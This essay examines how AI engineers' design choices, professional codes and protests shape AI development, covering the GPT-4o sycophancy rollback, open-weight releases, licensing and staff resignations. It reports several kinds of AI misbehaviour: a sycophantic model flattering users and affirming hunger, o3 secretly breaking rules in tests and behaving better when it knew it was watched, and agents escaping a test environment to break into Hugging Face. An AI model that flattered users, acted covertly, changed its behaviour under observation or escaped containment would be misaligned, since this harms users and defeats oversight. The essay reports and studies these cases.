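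Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people who cite the dilemma tend to neglect Collingridge's remedies. He advised keeping several options open, choosing designs that still work tolerably when someone has made a mistake, and being wary of relying on a few very large units. An engineer who can't predict what a design will do can still use this advice, because she can find out how hard the design would be to undo. For instance, she can keep the old version running for a month, or avoid building ten other systems on an untested one.

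### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. The developer Simon Willison had found the company's first explanation lacking in detail. Willison (2025) compared its second explanation to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in an AI's personality.

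That second explanation, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the reinforcement learning behind each update. Several reward signals rate the model's answers on correctness, safety and whether users like them, among other things, and someone has to decide how much each signal counts. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data.

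One extra signal can change a model's character without anyone intending it. Suppose that the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give the honest answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9. If users' ratings make up a share w of the total, the scores are

honest: 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.6 × w = 0.8 − 0.2w

flattering: 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The honest answer scores higher as long as w is below 0.4. An engineer who raises w from 0.35 to 0.45 may consider this a small adjustment, but training will now favour flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that something similar had happened, with changes that had each looked good separately combining to weaken the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

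The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the few users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had already been discussing the risk. Some of the experts who talk at length with each new model said this one felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user feedback than to the experts' impression, and released the update.

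The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. When one person pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, ChatGPT wrote lines celebrating hunger, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

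Individual judgement mattered first when engineers chose and weighted the reward signals, and again when testers gave their opinions of the result. Managers then overruled the testers because the company's metrics were good. The managers deserve some sympathy, because "slightly off" was weak evidence against good metrics, and ten examples of answers praising dangerous plans would have been harder to dismiss. But they could have asked for such examples. They also treated users' approval as evidence that the update was good, even though the new signal had trained the model partly to win that approval. The trial was therefore a poor check on the new signal.

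The testers did have an effect later. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the figures look good. That rule could influence many models after GPT-4o, but like the company's other safety rules, it depends on OpenAI to enforce it on itself.

### What a company can take back

OpenAI could withdraw the update in about a day because GPT-4o ran on computers the company controlled, but it could not undo what people had done on the model's advice. Users can also make a hosted model harder to remove. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained about the loss that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days.

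A written specification of a model's character is easy to edit, but its effects can last because engineers use it to train one model after another. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Anthropic published a new version in January 2026 that gives reasons for most of its guidance to Claude, and the company uses Claude to produce training examples based on it. One sentence may therefore influence thousands of examples. If Anthropic later deletes that sentence, engineers also have to find and replace those examples, or the next model may learn the old rule from them. Both companies let anyone copy their documents freely, so good and bad ideas can also spread to other developers.

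Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. In early 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. Safeguards in published weights are also easy to remove. Later that year, *BadLlama*, by Pranav Gade and colleagues, reported undoing the safety training of one version of Llama 2 for less than $200. A company that finds a fault in published weights can release a better version, but it can't make anyone use it.

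Permanence has advantages as well. Outside researchers can study open weights without asking permission, and a clinic that depends on such a model doesn't have to worry that the developer will withdraw it. But a company that holds its weights back can still publish them later, while one that publishes them can't change its mind. Suppose that waiting a year would cost the public $20 million in lost benefits. There is a 3% chance that the model has an unnoticed ability that would cause $1 billion of harm if the weights were public, and a year of running it as a hosted service would reveal that ability 80% of the time. On average, waiting prevents

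0.03 × 0.8 × $1,000,000,000 = $24,000,000

of harm, which makes it just worthwhile. If a rival were likely to publish an equally dangerous model during that year, waiting would prevent much less.

### How well written specifications work

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update, so a written rule can fail when the reward signal favours the opposite behaviour. Rules work better when engineers train a model on them directly. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's model o3 to reason about a short written policy against acting covertly. In tests that tempted it to break rules secretly, it did so 13% of the time before this training and 0.4% afterwards. Part of the improvement may have come from the model recognising more often that it was being tested, which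 the researchers found also made it behave better.

The reasons given in a specification can affect a model's behaviour, as well as the rules. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Chloe Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that explained the same cheese preferences in different ways, then taught the models those preferences. The model whose documents attributed the preferences to pro-American values also expressed such values on other subjects, while the one whose documents attributed them to a concern for affordability favoured affordability. This is fairly direct evidence that people who write specifications can influence behaviour they never mention.

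*How well do models follow their constitutions?* (2026), by a team including Neel Nanda, tested Claude models against about 200 rules taken from Anthropic's constitution. Sonnet 4, an older model, broke the rule in about 15% of the tests, while the newer Sonnet 4.6 did so in about 2%. Anthropic had also improved its training in other ways, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to the constitution.

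Specifications also leave a lot undecided. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues gave 12 leading models more than 300,000 generated requests that forced a choice between two worthwhile values, such as fairness and profit. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 of them. OpenAI's models broke the Model Spec 5 to 13 times as often as usual on the requests where they disagreed most with one another, and the researchers found that many of the relevant passages were vague or contradictory. In such cases, the people who choose the training examples probably have more influence than those who wrote the specification.

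### When rivals converge

A determinist can accept all this about one company's models and still doubt that it matters for AI as a whole. Developers train on much of the same text and sell to the same customers. If flattery keeps users and caution annoys them, every company will drift towards flattery, and one team's careful design choice will disappear within a few versions.

The evidence on sycophancy supports the sceptic. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. So when OpenAI withdrew its update, it removed an extreme case of behaviour that its rivals' models also showed. Successful methods also spread quickly. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and about four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable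 model.

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that models from the same company tended to have similar priorities, and that those priorities differed between companies. Claude models, for example, put more weight on ethical responsibility, and Gemini models on emotional depth. The researchers had looked for questions that would divide the models, so their results probably exaggerate how much the models differ in ordinary use. But the differences had persisted through several years of intense competition.

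Convergence can also preserve one team's choice. Two Anthropic engineers started the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software, and the company published it in November 2024. OpenAI adopted it the following March, and Google announced its support in April. Arthur's model predicts this kind of convergence, in which a few early choices determine which design everyone ends up with. The first version had no standard way to check who was allowed to connect. Its maintainers added one in March 2025, when far fewer systems depended on the protocol than a year later.

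The sceptic is most likely to be right about features that customers notice and pay for, because competition will push every company towards them. The sceptic's argument is weaker for shared tools, tests and protocols, where companies gain from using whatever the others use. An engineer who wants her work to last may do better to improve one of these while it is new than to perfect a single model. But most proposed standards never attract many users, and she can't know in advance whether hers will.

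## Do professional codes and norms change what AI engineers do?

Engineers share standards of conduct as well as technical standards. A company can usually replace one engineer who refuses to do something dangerous, but not if every qualified engineer would refuse for the same reason. Some professions come fairly close to this. For example, a structural engineer who won't approve an unsafe bridge knows that the next engineer the client asks could lose her licence for approving it.

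### How professions bind their members

People must meet entry requirements before they can practise medicine or approve the design of a bridge. An American engineer who wants a licence typically needs an accredited degree, about four years of supervised work and passes in two exams. During those years she learns what her colleagues expect of one another, including the expectations the profession has written into a code. If someone complains about her, other members of the profession usually judge the case. They can bar her from certain work by taking away her licence, because doing that work without one is illegal.

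In 1981 two walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. A steel company had proposed a change to the rods that held up the walkways. The change doubled the load on some connections, and the structural engineers approved the drawings without checking its effect. After a judge found the two engineers in charge grossly negligent, Missouri's licensing board revoked their licences.

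Doctors can lose their licences too, and courts decide whether a doctor was negligent largely by asking what competent doctors would have done. But professionals are often reluctant to judge one another. In a survey of American doctors that Catherine DesRoches and colleagues published in 2010, 17% knew of a colleague who was impaired or incompetent, and only about two-thirds of that group had reported the most recent case.

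Most American states also exempt engineers from licensing if they design products for their employer, so engineers who design cars usually don't need a licence. An AI engineer's position is closer to a car engineer's than to a bridge designer's.

### Codes without licences

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for computing, adopted a professional code in 1972 and last updated it in 2018. Under the current version, members should take "extraordinary care" over risks in machine-learning systems. If they can't reliably predict a system's future risks, they must keep reassessing them or not deploy the system. That rule fits frontier models well, and an engineer who took it seriously might object to a release.

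The ACM can expel a member who breaks its code, but AI engineers don't need to be members, and expulsion would have little effect on most of them. Ben Green argues in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021) that neither the ACM nor the IEEE, the main society for electrical engineers, has the power to punish violations in a way that matters. The ACM and the IEEE Computer Society also approved a joint code for software engineers, the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*. Its preamble warns that aspirations without details can become "high sounding but empty". The code includes those details, but no sanctions back it.

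Some American engineers tried to bring software under the licensing system. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. The ACM soon withdrew from the effort, arguing that licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable. A national exam followed in 2013, but only 81 people took it over five sittings, and the examiners dropped it in 2019. Hardly any software jobs required a licence, so few people had a reason to get one.

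### An experiment with the ACM code

A code might still influence people who are free to ignore it. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* with 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals who had at least five years' experience. Participants imagined joining a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then said what they would do in 11 situations, most of them based on problems programmers had described online.

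The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or for professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's diesel cars ran software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while a test was under way. The professionals willing to write such software were

with the code: 21 of 49, or 43%

without it: 21 of 56, or 38%

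These groups are small, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide. It runs from a share of willing people about 13 percentage points lower with the code to one 24 points higher. Even if the code dissuaded one professional in ten, the effect could easily have gone undetected.

The comparison group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured only the code's additional effect. Participants were also only saying what they would do, with no manager waiting for the software and no salary at stake. Engineers at work might behave worse under pressure, or better once they could see who would get hurt. Reading a code once is also different from spending years among colleagues who would notice if you broke it. McNamara and colleagues therefore provide fairly good evidence that handing developers a code achieves little, but almost none about the effect of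 a profession that enforces one. In earlier research on business codes, several studies found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, while others found no effect.

News of the real scandal may have influenced the students more than the code did. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case would have written the software, while 12 of the other 44 would have. But the researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, and students who follow such news may already care more about ethics. If the news did influence them, they may have been responding to punishment as much as to ethics, since an American court had sentenced a Volkswagen engineer to 40 months in prison in 2017.

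### What engineers do about their concerns

Real cases can show what engineers do when a manager is waiting for their work. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 software engineers in 2022 about ethical concerns they had faced at work, and interviewed 21 of them. The engineers volunteered, so their answers can't show how common such concerns are, but they do show how attempts to act on them succeeded or failed.

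Engineers had the most success raising problems when fixing them was also in the company's interest. One engineer reported an error in a simulation of construction cranes, and his employer investigated at once because there had been several well-publicised crane accidents. The same man later worked on software that rounded the locations of houses and would have wrongly denied some owners insurance. He proposed having the software flag borderline cases for a second look. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

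People who objected to a whole product or business had an even harder time. An engineer at a payday lender saw no point in raising his concern, because it would have amounted to asking the founders to close the company. A few engineers did stop something they objected to. One who worked on hospital software told his manager that he would not put patients at risk by rushing an update, and that the manager could fire him if he liked. The managers then reconsidered whether they needed the update.

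Savings, a family to support and immigration status all affected what people felt able to do. Some foreign workers in the United States who lose their job have to find another quickly or leave the country. A friendly boss could also make it harder to object.

Specialists whose job is to raise such concerns face similar obstacles. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Product teams were usually pleasant to the ethics workers but said there was no time before the launch. Managers rewarded revenue and user numbers, and the ethics workers could rarely produce comparable figures for their own work. Companies also reorganised so often that one intern had three bosses in three months. One worker, Kate, almost never said "ethics" or "fairness" and told teams she was there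 to help them make a better product.

*Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) found from 75 interviews that some ethics work had gained legitimacy by relying on automation and numbers. This helps explain how OpenAI could overrule testers who thought its 2025 update of GPT-4o felt slightly off. People will probably listen more to an engineer who can measure a fault, though some serious faults are hard to measure.

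More recent figures come from Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, who surveyed 421 software developers around San Francisco in mid-2024. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Asked what they would do if they felt pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a feature that could be used to surveil citizens, 74% said they would still build it. Only 26% would refuse or take the matter further. Suppose a manager asks three such developers in turn, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one agrees is

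1 − 0.26^3 ≈ 0.98

or 98%. If the manager is to fail half the time, about 79% of developers have to refuse. A norm that a quarter of engineers hold may matter a great deal to them and still hardly inconvenience their employers.

The question was hypothetical, the sample was not representative, and most of these developers probably don't build frontier models. They may also have complied for different reasons. In IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), the software founder Andrew Duca mentions fear of not finding another job and salaries large enough to make people ignore ethical problems. AI engineers at the leading companies can probably find other work more easily than most developers, but they also have more money to lose.

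Researchers who study AI seem to share many concerns. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. A strong majority wanted safety research to have higher priority, and wanted institutions to review work for possible harms before publication. In a 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 77% of participating AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But a professional norm also requires members of the profession to agree on what a colleague must not do, and to think less of one who does it. Selling and Strimling (2026), in *Shaping AI from within*, describe the research on AI developers as limited and often contradictory, so it is hard to say how close developers are to such agreement.

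### Impact statements at conferences

Scientific conferences have some of the power that AI's professional societies lack, because researchers need to publish to get jobs. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society, good and bad. Authors who thought this did not apply to their work could say so in the statement. The organisers also asked ethics reviewers to assess papers that had raised concerns, and rejected a few on ethical grounds.

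The separate statement was required for only one year, though ethics review continued. From 2021, authors instead filled in a checklist, where one of many questions was whether they had discussed possible harms. ICML, another leading conference, began requiring impact statements in 2024, but many authors used the ready-made text it provided, which said that their work had many potential consequences and that none needed particular attention.

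The requirement made thousands of researchers consider, at least briefly, a question that most had never had to answer in a paper. Some may have changed their plans, though nobody has shown that the statements prevented any harmful research. Researchers wrote them after finishing the work, when it was too late to choose a safer project. Conferences also have little power over frontier developers, which can publish results on their own websites or keep them secret.

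### Staged release

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a small version. It withheld the largest, saying people might use it to produce fake news and spam. Researchers had usually published such models in full, and many accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model of 1.5 billion weights in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

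The delay was partly ineffective because two young researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full-sized model in August. But a norm of caution did change what one engineer did, though no employer or law required it. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also built a copy and planned to publish it, and he changed his mind after discussions that included people at OpenAI. He did not think GPT-2 itself was very dangerous, but he thought researchers should get into the habit of caution before someone built a model that was.

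In 2020 OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through a hosted service and did not publish its weights. By 2023 it would not disclose the size of GPT-4 either, citing both competition and safety. Companies that keep their weights private now commonly release a model to a few users first, as OpenAI did with Astra. Many developers of open models never adopted this practice, and publish each new model's weights all at once.

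Staged release probably lasted longer than NeurIPS's statements because it suited the companies, which could fix faults before most customers saw them and keep their methods from rivals. The caution may still have been sincere, but the practice is poor evidence that a norm can survive when it costs money.

### Empty promises or the beginnings of law

Thilo Hagendorff reviewed 22 sets of AI ethics guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020) and concluded that ethics often fails in practice because breaking the guidelines usually has no consequences. Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that AI developers had adopted principles similar to those of medical ethics but, unlike doctors, had no shared aim comparable to helping patients, no long professional history, no tested ways to turn principles into practice, and no legal or professional penalties.

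Green thinks weak ethics can be worse than useless, because legislators may not regulate companies that persuade the public they are regulating themselves. He cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who served on a European Commission expert group with only four ethicists among its 52 members. Metzinger's job was to draft red lines that AI must not cross, but he says industry representatives had them removed. Green also objects that ethics programmes focus on how individual engineers design products, even though executives decide which products to build.

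Urs Gasser and Carolyn Schmitt are more hopeful in *The Role of Professional Norms in the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They treat norms as one layer of governance alongside law. On this view, norms can prepare the ground for legislation and can give an employee who objects a standard to cite beyond her own opinion.

The first claim has some historical support. The American Medical Association adopted a code of ethics in 1847, decades before most states licensed doctors effectively, so medicine also had a code before it had much power to enforce it. The biologists who met at Asilomar agreed on precautions a year before a government agency turned them into rules. But these are favourable examples, and nobody has counted the codes that never led to enforceable rules. Doctors also wanted licensing partly because it kept out competitors, while frontier developers have less to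 gain from a system that lets their own staff refuse to approve a product.

There is less support for the second claim. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees worried that a job-matching service did not vet employers properly, and quoted the organisation's own code of ethics to senior managers. The same interviewee said that a director, in response to an ethical concern, told them their career in that small sector was practically over. Somebody there could exclude people from the occupation, but used that power against the person who had objected. Another engineer's company had a policy that nobody had to work on military software. A policy like that is more useful to a dissenter because it specifies what she may refuse and her managers have already agreed to it.

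The critics are mostly right about current AI codes. But their argument doesn't justify abandoning the codes, because a legislature or court that wanted to define careless AI engineering would have to start from some account of what careful engineers do.

### Oaths and licences

Many people have proposed that AI engineers take an oath like the Hippocratic oath. In 2018 the group Data for Democracy worked with Bloomberg and BrightHive on 20 principles for data scientists, one of which was "I will respect human dignity". An oath is easy to introduce, and somebody who has sworn one in front of friends may find it harder to break. But medical boards remove doctors for breaking rules that the boards can check, not for breaking an oath, and few of these principles are specific enough to check.

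Licences would have more force. BCS, the British professional body for computing, argued in 2024 that everyone in a high-stakes AI role should be a registered professional who meets independent standards of competence and ethics. Miklian and Hoelscher suggest that industry-wide standards like those of medicine and law could give developers a baseline and some protection.

An exam for AI engineers would be hard to write because experts don't agree on how to make a frontier model safe. Structural engineers can calculate whether a beam will hold, but no equivalent calculation exists for whether a model will deceive its users. Methods also change so fast that part of any syllabus would soon be out of date. A licence might reassure the public more than it should, which was part of the ACM's objection to licensing software engineers a quarter-century earlier.

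Licensing could also keep out capable people who never took the right degree, and protect established companies that can afford to train staff for the exam. Governments may not want to fight for it either. When Alberta's engineering regulator tried to stop unlicensed people from calling themselves software engineers, a judge ruled against it in 2023, and the province then changed the law to let them use the title. If a country did require licences, companies might move the work elsewhere.

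Licensing engineers may also put the duty on the wrong people. According to *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020), whether a company should build a particular tool is a question of business ethics, not one for developers to settle. In 2023, Sam Altman proposed to the US Senate that the government license companies that build very capable models. That would apply to executives' decisions, but it would not give engineers any more power to refuse to build a tool.

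A narrower scheme could license only the person who certifies that a frontier model is ready for release, much as a structural engineer signs the drawings for a building that dozens of unlicensed people helped design. The law could require her to see all the test results and state which risks nobody had been able to measure. She would have to guarantee that the tests were honest and adequate by the standards of the time, but not that the model was safe. If she approved a release carelessly, she could lose her career, and anyone the company asked instead would face the same risk. That threat could plausibly persuade four in five engineers to refuse to approve a release carelessly, while a pledge on a website is unlikely to persuade as many.

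The scheme would still depend on who employed the certifier. A structural engineer often works for a separate firm with many clients, but there are only a few frontier developers, and a certifier employed by one might own shares in it. She would need protection from dismissal, and preferably an employer other than the developer.

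## What have employees of AI companies changed by objecting or resigning?

AI engineers have no licensing board to support them when they refuse to do something, but they can protest together, talk to the press or leave. They have done all three since 2018, and companies have sometimes changed course soon afterwards. To judge how much employees influenced these changes, it helps to ask in each case what they demanded, what changed and how soon, what else could explain the change, and whether it lasted.

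### Project Maven

In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the software. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees, and eventually about 4,000, signed a letter saying that "Google should not be in the business of war". They demanded that Google cancel the project and promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned.

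Within about two months, the protesters got much of what they wanted. Google told staff on 1 June that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms, though they allowed other military work. Executives had defended the contract that spring, so the reversal is hard to explain without the protest.

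But giving in was fairly cheap. Leaked emails put the early value of the contract at about $15 million. If replacing an engineer cost Google $500,000, which is only a guess, the contract was worth

15,000,000 / 500,000 = 30

resignations, and a dozen people had already gone. The same emails showed that executives hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year. At that price it would have taken 500 resignations a year to make the work unprofitable, even if it had cost nothing to do.

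Project Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells to armies and intelligence agencies, took over much of the work. By 2025 the Pentagon had raised the limit on Palantir's contract for the Maven system to about $1.3 billion. The protest changed who built the system and perhaps delayed it a little.

In February 2025, less than seven years after making it, Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles, and two of its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI. A classified AI deal with the Pentagon followed in April 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Google could drop the pledge without asking the people who had demanded it, many of whom had probably left by then.

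### The revolt that restored Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Three senior researchers resigned that day, among them Jakub Pachocki, now the company's chief scientist (Mint, *Three senior OpenAI researchers resign after CEO Sam Altman ousted*). Over the next few days 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman. Many threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, which had offered them jobs. By the following Wednesday Altman was back as chief executive, a post he still holds, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

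No other staff action at an AI company has won so much so quickly. Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable, because employees could go without losing their salaries. Investors were also pressing the board. Employees had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, but many of them also thought the board had behaved recklessly and had never properly explained itself.

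This case counts against the hope that employees will restrain AI companies. The board was the only body with the legal power to overrule Altman, and according to Bloomberg's sources, some directors had clashed with him over how fast to develop and sell the technology. Employees who can force their company to be more careful can also force it to be less careful, depending on what most of them want.

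Some of the people most worried about safety apparently did not sign the letter. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* names four of them, including Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on the control of superintelligence, and the governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Leike did, however, call on the board to resign. Six months later, all four had left the company.

### The right to criticise

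When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, he refused to sign its exit agreement. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen the agreement, explains in a passage quoted by Willison that it banned former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the ban existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all the equity they had earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put Kokotajlo's equity at nearly $2 million.

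Piper published her account in May. Within about a week, OpenAI promised not to take back anyone's earned equity and released former employees from the ban, except where it also bound the company. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's equity. Leike's public resignation that same week added to the pressure, but there is no sign OpenAI was planning to change the agreement before Piper wrote about it.

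The change seems to have lasted. In September 2026 Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a post that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so, but three weeks later he no longer worked there. The Standard quotes the post in *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had a similar lifetime ban in some of its British contracts. Andreas Kirsch, a senior researcher, complained about it in a formal whistleblowing disclosure in September 2026 and says nothing happened. On 21 October, after resigning over Google's military work, he posted the clause online. The same day, Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had resigned for the same reason, told the BBC about the ban. Dozens of their former colleagues began discussing it at work, some by posting an emoji that read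 "1984".

Nine days later a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left, and by 3 November it had dropped the lifetime ban from contracts for new employees. Existing contracts still contain it. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that employees told the Washington Post they wanted it removed from those too. They have good reason to, because a company can change its mind about enforcement much more easily than it can rewrite a signed contract. There is no sign that Google changed the military work that both researchers had resigned over.

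### Leaving with a warning

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, was one of two researchers who resigned publicly in the same week of February 2026. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, biological weapons and other crises, and that he had seen how hard it was for people to let their values govern what they did. He did not ask Anthropic for any specific change. His letter got a lot of attention for a few days, but no known decision at Anthropic followed from it.

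Zoë Hitzig, an economist at OpenAI, made a more specific objection than Sharma. She resigned as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and wrote in the *New York Times* that people had told the chatbot their fears and medical problems believing it had nothing to sell them. She proposed other ways to pay for free access, and independent oversight of how the company used people's conversations. But she was one person opposing a large new source of income, and OpenAI went ahead with the advertisements.

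Unlike her, the staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July acted as a large group. The statement asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", so that governments could slow AI down later if they decided to. This was a milder request than the call to slow down that journalists often describe. It was mild enough for the bosses to sign, and Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory did. John Schulman, another signatory, valued the statement because it helped to make the possible need for coordination common knowledge. Researchers who had worried privately could now see how many of their colleagues and rivals agreed.

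The tools for verifying a pause were still far off that autumn. Tom Milton, an engineer whose company builds devices that check what AI chips are doing, estimated that only about 50 engineers in the world worked on this problem. He said in an interview, summarised in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), that if the United States and China agreed to a pause the next month, they could verify it only by shutting data centres down completely. Anthropic did report a prototype in October that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. Companies had other reasons to build such tools, so it is hard to say whether the statement sped up their development.

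Also in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR published a report on the break-in in late August. The report alarmed Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 7 September he resigned and wrote in a public post that the companies were "gambling with our lives" and that neither of his employers was acting responsibly.

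Coxon's resignation was unusual because people who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes two of them. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the more senior employees were, the more they worried.

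Altman and Amodei both endorsed pacing AI development soon afterwards. Amodei had already signed the July statement, so Coxon cannot have changed his mind, but Coxon may have made it awkward to stay quiet. Nolan attributes the companies' pauses in training partly to the concern staff expressed in July. The break-in and similar incidents explain those pauses at least as well, since the companies were investigating what their models had done.

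Several senators had AI safety proposals the week after Coxon resigned, but nobody has shown that Coxon prompted any of them. John Kennedy was about to introduce a bill for an AI "kill switch", Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators expected none of these to advance. By the end of November, more than two dozen House members had joined a new cross-party group on AI safety, but they had just been through an election in which more than half of voters told NBC that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

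### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, wanted AI companies to agree not to build models that hide their reasoning. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is planning to misbehave. Balesni and others at OpenAI proposed the agreement in August 2026, and he says he took the idea to a board member and a senior executive. OpenAI dismissed all three researchers on 1 October.

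OpenAI says that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them "for raising safety concerns or speaking out". The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times printed as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, a news site had claimed that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI investigated the leak and suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety non-profit Redwood Research, of receiving secrets from its staff. Its investigators found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal, an app OpenAI had not approved. The company says this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

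The researchers say they never leaked anything and never got a written explanation. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the break-in. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, and adds that "talking to METR was my job". OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to reporters.

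Outsiders cannot settle this because OpenAI has not published its evidence, and if a secret did leak, the company might be unable to describe the leak without revealing the secret again. Wang's case is the hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's account. The company told the Journal that it had no problem with her access to the email, so it is unclear what she did wrong. Another possibility is that the researchers broke a rule about messaging and OpenAI enforced it strictly because they had been a nuisance.

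In a letter of 8 October the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside safety organisations, and Korbak feared that it would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop. It has not stopped so far. OpenAI disclosed a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers worked inside the company, though METR said it had removed some of the findings they could share. In December Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #197* that OpenAI was allowing "at least some form of embedded evaluators". The letter may have helped, but Anthropic had already made a similar deal with METR, and OpenAI would have looked bad without one. OpenAI's research leaders also say they agree that keeping models' reasoning readable needs a commitment from the whole industry. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or to talk to outside organisations.

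### Why companies sometimes give way

Employees have leverage mainly because few people can do their work. A frontier developer may need months to replace a good researcher, who may take what she knows to a rival. Leike and Schulman both moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024. Companies therefore care a great deal about what potential recruits think of them, and reports that a company treats its staff badly can discourage people from joining it.

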